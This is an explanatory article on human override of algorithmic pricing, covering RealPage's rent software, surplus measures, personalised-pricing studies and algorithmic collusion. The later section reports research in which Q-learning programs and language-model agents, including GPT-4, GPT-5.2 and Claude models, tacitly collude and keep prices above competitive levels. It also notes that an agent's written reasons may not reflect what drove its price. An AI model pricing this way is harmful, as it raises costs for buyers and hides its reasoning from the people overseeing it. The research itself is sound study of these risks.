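# Human override of AI price setting that harms consumers

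## How software sets prices and where a person can step in

Human override of algorithmic pricing occurs when a person replaces a price that software has set or recommended. Many sellers already do this for commercial reasons. A separate and newer question is whether the law should guarantee the power to override the software's price when it leaves buyers worse off.

*Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". Here, a pricing algorithm is any such program, including one that only recommends a price. Of the 71 pricing managers who answered the paper's survey, about two thirds worked for companies that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. But about half of those companies changed prices once a quarter or less often. The sample was small and leaned towards large, long-established firms.

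Software can vary a price in two ways. Dynamic pricing changes it with demand, supply or time for all buyers, as when a food-delivery company resets its delivery fee every ten minutes. Personalised pricing, which recent US laws call surveillance pricing, uses data about the individual buyer, so two people may see different fees for the same delivery at the same moment. A person checking personalised prices may therefore have to review a different price for each customer, rather than one price for everyone.

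### Four kinds of pricing software

The simplest pricing programs are if-then repricers, which remain far more common in online retail than programs that learn. A seller writes a rule such as "if a rival has the lowest price, charge one dollar less; otherwise keep my price", and the program applies it around the clock. Amazon offers a free repricer to merchants who sell in its store. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing* page, a rule can track the lowest price on Amazon, the lowest price elsewhere, the merchant's own recent sales, or the Featured Offer (the offer Amazon displays most prominently, also known as the Buy Box). The merchant sets a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum, and price updates usually take less than 15 minutes. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a simplified repricer with only nine possible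 prices and counted 67,068 distinct strategies that a seller could configure. Few sellers will search through so many, so the defaults and ready-made strategies that vendors supply matter more.

Forecast-and-optimise systems estimate how sales respond to price, then search for the prices that best meet a stated goal. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, PricingAI, which PepsiCo uses in the United States and Mexico. A statistical model estimates each product's price elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one percent change in price. Because PepsiCo changes its regular prices only once or twice a year, each product provides little data on how price affects its sales, so the model pools data across brands, pack sizes, flavours and retailers. An optimiser then compares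 combinations of prices for more than 40 product groups at once, because raising the price of a large bag leads some shoppers to buy the small one instead. Zalando, the online fashion retailer, uses a similar system for around 600,000 products.

The price a system chooses depends on its goal as much as on its forecast. Suppose a product sells for $1, costs 60 cents to supply and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10 percent cuts unit sales by about 13 percent. Revenue falls by nearly 5 percent, and profit rises by about 8 percent. Given the same forecast, a system that maximises revenue would reject the increase and one that maximises profit would accept it. PepsiCo's users choose between revenue, profit and a mixture of the two.

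Self-learning systems use the results of past prices to improve their pricing. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a cycle in which the seller varies the price a little, fits a straight-line demand curve to the newest sales, computes the price that would maximise revenue on that line, and moves part of the way towards it. If the fitted line is 100 − 2*p* units at price *p*, the target is $25, and a seller charging $21 who moves halfway will charge $23 next. Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most numerical reward over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an early large trial at Tmall, Alibaba's online mall, where such a system began setting the real prices of thousands of products in July 2018. Learning from scratch on live customers would have lost money, so the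 engineers first trained it on past decisions made by human specialists and older rules. Alibaba still uses a reinforcement-learning model to set discounts at Tao Factory, a marketplace on its Taobao platform.

Tao Factory has also tested a language-model agent, a pricing program built on the same technology as chatbots. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AIGP* that the test ran for more than 60 days. The platform makes pricing decisions for about 200,000 products a day, and they take effect the next day. The model receives sales history, competitors' figures, product reviews and business goals, writes out its reasoning, and then outputs a change to the discount. It receives no profiles of individual shoppers, so its prices are dynamic but not personalised. For a well-reviewed children's desk in the back-to-school season, it set the price at 85 percent of list, where an older model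 had proposed 71 percent. Ma and colleagues count the difference as preserved margin, but it also means a higher price for the buyer. Agents in research settings can be much simpler. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) examines one that sets a price each period based on the record of the last 100 periods, a prompt that stresses profit, and notes that it rewrites each time.

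### One rent, from data to lease

The best-documented example of how software sets a price comes from a US government lawsuit against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to apartment landlords. The amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), describes how two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, allegedly arrived at a rent. RealPage settled without admitting the allegations, and the settlement changes several of the steps, so the account applies to the products as they stood in January 2025.

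Suppose a group of similar one-bedroom apartments rented for $2,000 a month. Overnight, the software collected new data from the building and competing landlords on rents actually paid, discounts, lease terms, visits and applications. It forecast how many leases the building should have signed by then and compared that with the actual number. If the two numbers differed, or if competitors' rents had changed, it recommended a new rent. To decide how large the change should be, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, then used those estimates to work out how far the rent could rise while still filling the target number of apartments. The software would not recommend a rent below a minimum that it derived from competitors' rents, but it could go above the corresponding maximum.

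The property manager had until 9:30 a.m. to accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter another. The software then used that figure to set a rent for each combination of apartment, start date and lease length, adjusting for the view, how long the apartment had been empty and how many leases would expire at the same time. When a tenant signed at one of those rents, the new lease became part of the data for the next night's run.

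A manager could replace the recommendation with her own figure, but the software then used that figure to calculate the adjustments for individual apartments. The government therefore alleged that even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would charge rents that reflected competitors' private data. An override was also short-lived, because a new recommendation arrived every day.

### Who has the last word

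Spann and colleagues distinguish full delegation of a pricing decision to software from partial delegation, which managers call "human in the loop". The phrase covers very different practices, so it helps to separate three arrangements.

Some pricing software only recommends prices, which take effect only when a person adopts them. At PepsiCo, for example, planners compare scenarios before they settle on a price list.

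Software may instead set the price unless a person intervenes. An Amazon merchant who does nothing gets the price that the rule produces. The same product can work either way, depending on a setting. RealPage's products recommended rents by default, but they also had an auto-accept setting that put the recommended rents into effect without a person's review if the landlord did nothing.

Finally, software may decide alone, so that nobody can replace the price before a buyer pays it. In an experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, each participant configured a pricing algorithm that then competed for 50 periods, during which the participant could not revise it. Outside the laboratory, whether software decides alone often depends on whose role is considered. An UberX driver, for example, cannot change the surge price that Uber's algorithm sets, but Uber controls the algorithm.

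The time between calculating a price and selling at it also matters. It is months for PepsiCo's price list, a night for Tao Factory and a few minutes for an Amazon repricer. A person can in principle intervene in all three cases, but with the repricer, some customers will usually have paid by then.

### What counts as an override

An override occurs when a person replaces the software's price with another. Laws and company policies easily confuse overrides with several similar forms of human control.

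People who set the software's goal or limits shape many prices in advance, but the software still computes each one. Spann and colleagues studied a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums whose managers insisted on keeping a human in the loop. The managers did this by writing constraints, not by replacing individual prices. For instance, they limited price gaps between similar goods so that the software could not price a plush raccoon at $10 and a plush penguin at $90. At Tao Factory, the code limits the discount rate, which is the share of the list price that the buyer pays. The rate may move by at most 0.2 a day and must stay between 0.5 and 1. If a product sells at 0.6 of its list price and the model outputs 0.45, a rule raises the rate to 0.5 before the price is published, and no person reviews the product.

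Approval is consent to a price before it takes effect. A manager who rejects the software's price must also choose what buyers will pay instead, called the fallback price, to complete the override. By this definition, the RealPage manager who kept yesterday's rent was also overriding the software, with yesterday's rent as the fallback, although the software listed "keep" and "override" as separate choices.

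Shutting down the software stops it from setting further prices. Amazon merchants can start and stop their pricing rules at any time, according to Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* page. But stopping a rule does not replace a bad price with a better one, and it also stops the rule from setting good prices.

A customer appeals a price after the sale, which may get that one person a refund or a corrected bill. Overriding the price before the sale spares every later buyer from it, including those who would never have complained.

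The number of overrides is a poor measure of how far people depart from the software. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted when the final rent was within 1 percent of it, and by that measure landlords accepted 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. But more than 85 percent of final rents were within 5 percent of the recommendation. If the old rent was $2,000 and a manager lowers a recommended $2,100 to $2,070, the manager has overridden the software, but the tenant still pays $70 more than before.

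### Ability, right and duty

A person can technically override a price when the interface accepts another price and they have permission to enter it. Amazon lets the owner of a merchant account decide which employees may use the pricing tool, so a shop assistant who notices an absurd price may be unable to change it. Even with permission, overriding a price can take more work than accepting it. The government alleged that RealPage's customers could accept many recommendations with one action but had to reject them one at a time, with a written business reason for each.

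An override right is a legally protected power to override a price set by software, which its holder may choose not to use. The law must protect the holder from a vendor who might remove the override function, an employer who might punish its use, or a platform that might demote the seller for using it. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) in the RealPage case, which a court approved in May 2026, protects landlords from their vendor by forbidding RealPage from impeding overrides, but it does not require any landlord to charge less.

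An override duty is a legal obligation to override a price when stated conditions, called its trigger, are met. Unlike a right to override, a duty binds a person who would rather leave the price alone. A duty also presupposes that the person can carry it out, and nobody can replace a price in time if the software publishes it and makes sales at it within seconds.

### Two test cases

A retail manager who can override any price might have 40,000 products to watch, each repriced by software once a day. If she spent a whole eight-hour day checking prices, she would have 0.72 seconds per product. At one minute per price, she would review 480, or 1.2 percent. A law could give her the right to override all 40,000 prices without changing anything for the 39,520 she doesn't review. On paper, the software's price stands unless she intervenes, but in practice the software alone sets the price of any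 product she doesn't see. A duty to override would change her position sharply, because she would be responsible for prices she had no time to read, unless something alerted her to the ones that triggered the duty.

A landlord whose auto-accept setting is on by default may not review every rent change. According to the government, RealPage's default settings automatically accepted changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, and internal guidance told staff to confirm during set-up that auto-accept was on. If the software recommends raising the rent on the $2,000 apartments by 5 percent, to $2,100, the increase exceeds the daily limit and waits for a person to review it. If partial auto-accept is also on, the rent rises by the 3 percent limit, to $2,060, without anyone having to review it.

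The landlord approved at most a range of rents, not the specific rent of $2,060, though they could have changed the parameters or turned the function off at any time. If the landlord never touched the defaults, the vendor chose the range as well. In the words of the complaint, the landlord "functionally delegates pricing authority to RealPage" within the limits. The judgment requires each user to set the parameters individually. The landlord then chooses the range, which is control through limits, but no one reviews each rent within it. A landlord who notices the increase the next morning can override it for the next applicant, but a tenant who signed the evening before still owes $2,060 a month until the lease ends.

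## What it means for a price to reduce consumer welfare

The tenant who signed at $2,060 pays $60 a month more than the old rent. Whether the software made her worse off depends partly on whether we count the landlord's gain alongside her loss and partly on which other rent we compare hers with, and either choice can reverse the answer.

### Consumer surplus and total surplus

Suppose the tenant would have paid up to $2,300 a month rather than lose the apartment. At $2,060, her consumer surplus is $240 a month, the gap between the most she would have paid and what she pays. A market's consumer surplus is the sum of this gap over all buyers. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the sellers' profit.

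Suppose buyers want 100 − *P* units of a good when the price is *P* dollars, and each unit costs the seller $20 to supply. At a price of $40, buyers take 60 units. The buyer who values the good most values it at nearly $100 and the last buyer values it at $40, so buyers' surplus per unit falls steadily from about $60 to zero. Their total surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 60 = $1,800. The seller makes $20 on each of the 60 units, or $1,200, which brings total surplus to $3,000.

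Now the price rises to $60 and sales fall to 40 units. Consumer surplus drops to $800, profit rises to $1,600 and total surplus falls to $2,400. Of the $1,000 that buyers lose, $800 goes to the seller, because buyers now pay $20 more for each of the 40 units. Buyers lose the other $200 on the 20 units they no longer buy, each of which was worth more to a buyer than the $20 it cost to supply. The seller also loses $400 of profit on those units. Economists call this combined $600 loss, which nobody gains, a deadweight loss.

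A price of $60 is also the most profitable in this market, so software that maximised profit with an accurate forecast would choose it. The increase lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus, so a law using either measure would treat it as harmful.

### What "consumer welfare" means in antitrust

The meaning of "consumer welfare" has long been disputed. Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that it was the only legitimate goal of US antitrust law. But he counted producers' surplus as well as consumers', a sum that standard textbooks call total welfare, and described consumer welfare as "merely another term for the wealth of the nation", as ProMarket (2022), an economics publication at the University of Chicago, points out. The Supreme Court adopted Bork's phrase within a year without settling what it meant.

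*The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox* (Orbach, 2010) accuses Bork of confusing basic economic concepts and describes the two camps that formed afterwards. One holds that "consumer welfare" should mean consumer surplus, and the other that it should mean total surplus, which transfers of money between buyers and sellers do not change. Charles Rule, who had led antitrust enforcement in the Reagan administration, told a federal commission in 2005 that consumer welfare and total welfare were two labels for the same concept. Earlier usage supports the consumer-surplus camp. According to ProMarket's *The Corruption of Consumer Welfare* (2022), a small but consistent body of writing before 1978 linked the phrase to high output, low prices and competitive profits.

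The case for total surplus rests on Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which counts a change as efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully, whether or not they do (Hovenkamp, 2021). The increase from $40 to $60 fails this test because the seller's extra $400 could not cover the buyers' $1,000 loss. If a price increase passed the test, a law based on total surplus would allow it even though buyers lost. A right to override prices that harm buyers therefore has to define consumer welfare as consumer surplus.

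Neither measure is quite the same as well-being. Orbach borrows an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook, in which cheap heroin gives an addict a large consumer surplus because the measure is based on what the addict is willing to pay, whether or not the drug is good for them.

### When the two measures disagree

Forty people want a good that costs nothing to supply. Ten of them value it at $100, twenty at $60 and ten at $30. A seller who must charge everyone the same price earns the most at $60, with $1,800 from 30 buyers. A price of $100 would earn $1,000, and $30 would earn $1,200. Software then learns to tell the groups apart and charges them $90, $55 and $25.

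| Buyers | Value of the good | Surplus each at $60 | Group price | Surplus each at the group price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $40 | $90 | $10 |
| 20 | $60 | $0 | $55 | $5 |
| 10 | $30 | $0 (do not buy) | $25 | $5 |

Consumer surplus falls from $400 to $250, while total surplus rises from $2,200 to $2,500. Thirty of the 40 buyers gain $5 each, or $150 in total, and the other ten lose $30 each, or $300 in total. The average price paid falls from $60 to $56.25, so anyone watching average prices would see an improvement. Profit rises by $450, which is more than enough to compensate the ten buyers who lose, but nothing obliges the seller to do so.

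Going back to $60 for everyone would restore the $300 but shut ten people out of the market again. A person could do better for buyers by replacing only the $90 price with $60, which would raise consumer surplus to $550. The seller would still make $1,950, more than the $1,800 it made from a single price. Overriding only the few highest prices can therefore be better than switching the software off, provided the seller keeps offering the low ones.

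Total surplus rises in this example only because ten new people buy. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the literature, finding that charging different prices raises total welfare only if it significantly raises output by reaching buyers who were previously left out. The paper adds that finer personalisation generally moves welfare from consumers to suppliers, since each price can be closer to the most the buyer would pay. *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of demand curves, any further information a seller has about buyers lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus. For others, it raises total surplus and lowers consumer surplus, as in the table.

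### Personalised prices in the field

The most direct field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an online service that matches job seekers with employers and charges the employers a monthly fee. Dubé and Misra ran two experiments with the company in 2015, reported in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). In the first, 7,867 prospective customers who reached the payment page each saw one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 cut sign-ups by only a quarter, so the company had been charging far less than it profitably could.

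Employers had already described themselves and their vacancies when they registered. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and estimated how each affected an employer's interest in the service and sensitivity to price. In their model, an employer with interest *a* and price sensitivity *b* has an expected surplus of ln(1 + e^(*a* − *bp*)) / *b* at price *p*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.01, the employer has a 50 percent chance of buying at $100 and an expected surplus of $69. At $200, the chance falls to 27 percent and the surplus to $31.

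With these estimates, the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Compared with the single price, personalisation raised expected revenue per prospective customer by 19 percent, from $39.01 to $46.57, and cut average consumer surplus by 25 percent, from $95.22 to $71.41. Yet 63 percent of employers would have paid less than $327 with personalised prices. Because serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, nearly all the extra revenue was profit, but buyers lost much more than ZipRecruiter gained, so total surplus also fell.

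ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499 because they doubted predictions so far above the tested prices and worried about losing customers' goodwill. Their cap reduced the loss of consumer surplus from 25 percent to 2 percent, and revenue was still 8 percent higher than at $327. Only about a quarter of the recommended prices exceeded even $399, so the cap removed most of the harm by changing a minority of prices. The managers set this limit in advance and did not review individual quotes, but the result suggests that a person with little time should review the highest prices first.

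In the second experiment, about 5,300 new small employers saw a price of $99, $249 or a personalised amount capped at $499. Sign-up rates were 23, 15 and 15 percent, and revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59. The model had predicted these results closely. The evidence that personalised prices earned more than the $249 price was weaker (*p* = 0.069). The experiment could measure purchases but not surplus, so the welfare figures still depend on the model.

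Restricting the seller's data did not reliably help buyers. When Dubé and Misra withheld some of the employers' answers from the pricing step and recomputed the prices, consumer surplus in several cases fell further than it had with the full data.

Newer studies use records of real purchases but simulate the personalised prices. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) examines Liftago, a ride-hailing company in Prague where drivers bid for each trip and riders choose among the bids. It uses data on 1.9 million ride requests by 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018. The simulated personalised prices lowered consumer surplus by 2.5 percent and raised overall surplus by 5.2 percent, compared with a single platform-set price for each trip. According to the team's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*,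 62.5 percent of riders gained.

A working paper from October 2026 by Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano applies a similar method to groceries. According to Market Business News' *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more*, it models 20,748 loyalty-card holders at one US supermarket in 2018. In the model, personalised prices raise profit by 7.1 percent and benefit 84.1 percent of shoppers, but total consumer surplus falls. The model leaves out competing supermarkets, though shoppers who are made worse off might switch to one.

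In all three studies, as in the 40-buyer example, most buyers gain, but the minority loses more in total than the majority gains. These prices would be allowed under a law that counted how many buyers gain, but not under one that added up consumer surplus.

### Choosing the benchmark

A price reduces consumer surplus only in comparison with some other price, and the law must specify that other price before anyone decides how large a gap should count. Suppose that in the market with demand of 100 − *P*, the software now charges everyone $50. Consumer surplus is higher than it was last week, when the software charged $60, but lower than it would be under the manager the software replaced, who would have charged $40.

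| Benchmark | Benchmark price | Consumer surplus at the benchmark price | Effect of charging $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $20 | $3,200 | −$1,950 |
| Last week's price | $60 | $800 | +$450 |
| Price a person would have set | $40 | $1,800 | −$550 |
| Price other buyers pay | $50 | $1,250 | none |

The competitive price is the price that rivalry between sellers would produce, which in this simple market equals the unit cost. It is the only one of the four benchmarks that can identify a price that has been too high for years. However, no one can look it up, and unit cost is often a poor stand-in for it. ZipRecruiter's cost of serving one more employer was close to zero, so by that standard even its lowest test price, $19, was far too high. But a company that charged unit cost would never recover the cost of building the service.

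Last week's price has the advantage of being on record, but it may have been unusually high or low. Every personalised price that Dubé and Misra computed exceeded ZipRecruiter's old price of $99, so all the employers lost by that benchmark, but 63 percent gained when the benchmark was $327. Costs and demand also change between weeks, and a seller who knew that last week's price would be the benchmark could raise prices shortly before switching on the software.

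*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows how to bound the change in consumer surplus when a seller divides its customers into groups, using only the prices and quantities before and after the division. The method assumes that demand stays the same and that a single seller sets the most profitable price each time.

Suppose such a seller has no unit costs and sells 100 units at $10. It then charges one group $8 and sells 70 units, and charges another group $12 and sells 40. The $12 group brings in $480. If more than 48 of its members would have bought at $10, the seller would have earned more by charging them $10, so at most 48 would have. At least 52 of the original 100 buyers must therefore be in the $8 group, and together they save at least $104. The $12 group loses at most $2 on each of 48 units, or $96. Consumer surplus therefore rises, whatever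 the exact shape of the demand curve.

If the high price is instead $14 and 36 units sell at it, consumers lose overall, because those 36 buyers together lose at least $144 and the 70 buyers at $8 gain at most $140. With a high price of $13 and 38 units, the sales data are consistent with either a gain or a loss. Thereze and Vaidya propose the method as a screening tool that regulators could use to determine when sales data are enough to answer the question and when a fuller study is needed.

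The price a person would have set is the benchmark closest to the idea of an override, because comparing against it shows what the software changed. Once the software has taken over, that price is hypothetical unless the seller keeps some products or customers under manual pricing. ZipRecruiter's managers chose $249 for the second experiment, well below the estimated optimum of $327, partly because similar prices were common in their industry. Capped personalised pricing cut consumer surplus by 11 percent relative to $249 and by 2 percent relative to $327. But human pricing is not always better for consumers. People had set the price at $99 before the experiments, and after seeing the data they raised it permanently to $249.

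To judge whether a personalised price harms a consumer, the best comparison is the price other buyers pay, because anyone can check it by comparing two screens. The US think tank Groundwork Collaborative and two partners made this comparison on Instacart, a grocery-delivery service. Groundwork's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports on 437 shoppers in four cities who added the same items to their carts at the same time. Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork, argues in Marketplace's *The price tag might be an endangered species* (2026) that a fair price is a posted price that depends on the product, not the buyer. She estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four up to $1,200 a year.

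The economist Brian Albrecht objects that the study found no evidence that prices depended on shoppers' personal characteristics. His *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* lists randomised testing among the other reasons two people might see different prices. If chance decides who sees the higher price, a household would have to be unlucky all year to lose $1,200. The comparison also doesn't show what everyone would have paid without the test, which might have been the lower price, the higher one or something in between. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the programme in December 2025.

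Comparing the prices that different buyers pay does not reveal an increase that applies equally to all of them. When the price in the first example rises from $40 to $60 for everyone, no buyer pays more than another, but consumer surplus falls by $1,000. A law that covers both dynamic and personalised pricing would probably need more than one benchmark.

### Which buyers gain and which lose

Adding up surplus treats a dollar lost by one buyer as equal to a dollar gained by any other. Dubé and Misra also calculated measures that give more weight to buyers with little surplus, using the formula *S* = (average of *V*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *V* is each buyer's surplus. This is the ordinary average at *r* = 1, the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at *r* = −1. The harmonic mean falls sharply when any buyer has very little surplus. If two buyers have surpluses of $90 and $10,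 the three measures are $50, $30 and $18. If both have $40, all three are $40, so only the ordinary average is higher for the unequal outcome.

| Personalised prices compared with a single price | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, against $327 | −25% | +1% | +39% |
| $499 cap, against $327 | −2% | +17% | +49% |
| $499 cap, against $249 | −11% | −1% | +15% |

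Whether the same software helps or harms buyers depends on the row and column of the table. In every row, switching from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean reverses the result.

In this market, personalisation tended to favour smaller customers. Employers willing to pay more typically had 20 employees, and those willing to pay less typically had 10. This may not hold in other markets, since some buyers may be insensitive to price because they lack alternatives, not because they have plenty of money. At Liftago, riders who were insensitive to both price and waiting time lost about half their surplus, while the surplus of the most sensitive riders nearly tripled. Hamilton, Collins and Olsen (2026), in *When Pricing Gets Personal*, warn that location, device and behaviour can stand in for legally protected characteristics, so software may charge a protected group more without using the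 characteristic itself.

Surplus also depends on what people can afford. Someone who badly needs a medicine but has only $20 to spend adds at most $20 to consumer surplus, while a richer person with a milder complaint may add $200. *Antitrust's Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2024) argues that surplus measures are biased towards wealthy people and corporations for this kind of reason, and that welfare economists gave them up decades ago. Dubé and Misra's alternatives deal with only part of the objection, because they change how buyers' surpluses are combined but still base each surplus on willingness to pay.

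### Later supply and other markets

A low price can harm buyers later if it drives sellers away. Suppose the seller in the first example also has fixed costs of $1,500. At $40 it earns $1,200 before those costs, so it eventually closes, leaving buyers with no surplus. At $50 it breaks even, and buyers keep a surplus of $1,250. A person who overrode $50 with $40 would help current customers but harm later ones. Ride-hailing companies defend surge pricing on similar grounds, since higher fares can bring out more drivers.

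The Liftago study shows how much the measured harm can depend on which prices are compared. In its simulation, replacing the drivers' auction with a single price set by the platform for each trip cut consumer surplus by about a third and drivers' profits by about 75 percent. The share of requests that ended in a ride fell from 62.6 to 47.1 percent. The simulation assumes that drivers stay anyway, which is plausible for Liftago because it supplies only a small part of their income. On a larger platform many would leave, and riders would have fewer cars to choose from. Personalising the prices reduced consumer surplus by only a further 2.5 percent and raised drivers' profits by more than 13 percent. Comparing only personalised and uniform prices would therefore miss most of the harm, which came from the platform taking control of prices.

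A gain in one market can also cause a loss in another. *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* (Matsushima, 2026) models two sellers whose customers buy from both out of a single budget. One seller personalises its prices and sells more, which leaves customers with less to spend at the other, who must charge everyone the same price. When budgets are tight enough, total surplus across the two markets falls.

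### Harms outside the price

Surplus calculations usually leave out what it costs buyers to get a good price. Hamilton and colleagues note that people who think prices are unfair may stop buying, or spend time searching and avoiding the seller, and that opaque prices can erode trust. Small costs like these can change the result. If each of the 40 buyers in the earlier example spent $5 worth of time comparing offers, the thirty winners would be no better off than under the single price, and the other ten would each be $35 worse off. Consumer surplus would be $50 instead of $250.

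A loss of privacy is harder to express in dollars. A shopper may object to a seller knowing where she lives and what she bought last month, even if she gets a discount as a result. Replacing the price would not help her, because the seller would still have the data. Liftago's riders could have avoided most of this trade-off between privacy and price. In one simulation, the platform charged more for cars that would arrive sooner and used no information about individual riders. Its profit was 0.7 to 0.9 percent higher than under uniform pricing, and consumer surplus was also slightly higher.

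## How automated pricing can leave buyers worse off

Pricing software can leave buyers worse off in several ways, and human override works better against some than others. How well it works depends on whether a person watching the prices would notice a problem, and on how rival sellers would respond if that person changed a price.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Economists call high prices collusive only when each seller keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation that costs more than the cut earns. Sellers can collude tacitly, without any agreement, and some pricing algorithms learn to do so from sales results alone.

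Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration. In their simulated market, two sellers competed, and a separate Q-learning program, a simple form of reinforcement learning, set the price for each. A program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period, so it faced 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation and updated one entry after each period:

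new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate *α* sets how much weight the latest result gets, and *δ*, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs tried prices at random, but less often as time went on. Their profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from what competing sellers would earn to what a monopolist who owned both would earn, depending on the learning settings.

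The researchers tested whether the high prices simply meant that the programs had learned badly. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both run freely. The rival cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, typically reducing the program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent. Programs with no memory, which could not retaliate, priced close to the competitive level.

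The forced cut was effectively a human override, since a person replaced one seller's price for one period. Prices fell during a short price war and then returned to their old level. Forcing the cut for five periods instead of one produced a similar pattern. On an ordinary day, an observer would see two steady prices and no sign of the retaliation that sustains them.

People also collude tacitly, so *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people and trained Q-learning programs in the same laboratory market. Sixty simulated consumers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if it cost no more than 4, and competition would have driven the price to 1. Markets with two programs were more collusive than markets with two people, while markets with one of each had prices similar to those with two people. With three sellers, markets with a single program were more competitive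 than markets with three people. Replacing one of two programs with a person may therefore bring prices down to what people would charge, which is not necessarily the competitive price.

### Language-model agents

At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, and few sellers would wait that long. Language-model agents need no training in the market. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two agents built on GPT-4 competed for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and they rose further under a prompt that repeated the importance of profit than under one stating that lower prices increase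 sales.

Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. The agent then charged substantially more. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, which should make them more likely to undercut competitors, hardly changed the average price (1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it).

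In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, and the effect persisted. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

Models differ a good deal, however. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Markets made up entirely of Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers. Gemini markets captured 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove too many customers away, which left buyers worse off than under a monopolist.

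Real competitors will often use different models, but Lee found that this alone does not protect buyers. Mixed markets were on average about as collusive as single-model ones, and only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that other differences matter more. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, and a "patient" agent was told to maximise long-term profit.

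| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
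| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals, data or kinds of algorithm, but not when the only difference was that one had a larger model. The jump at three sellers is a reason not to treat any single number here as typical.

The information a pricing agent receives may matter as much as the model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that agents given the full record of both sellers' prices kept prices high, even though buyers always chose the cheaper seller. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, cut prices almost to the lowest level available. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. A seller could therefore lower its prices by changing the software's inputs,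 without overriding individual prices.

Language-model agents write down their plans, so they leave a person more to read than Q-learning programs do. But a careful human manager might also write a note about avoiding a price war, and a model's written reasons may not match what determined its price.

In Lee's market, if all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. If a human override cuts one seller's price to 1.50, that seller earns 0.34 and each rival's profit falls to 0.08. By the same demand formula, buyers recover a little over a third of the surplus they had lost relative to competition, as long as the other three prices don't change. If the rivals retaliate with their own cuts, buyers gain more for a while, but the first seller loses its extra profit.

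### Speed and commitment

Software can also keep prices high without learning to collude, by quickly matching rivals' price cuts. Suppose the market with demand of 100 − *P* and a unit cost of $20 now has two identical sellers that both charge $60. They split 40 sales and earn $800 a week each. If one seller cuts its price to $55, it wins all 45 sales and earns $1,575 a week. Once the rival matches the cut, each earns $787.50, less than before the cut.

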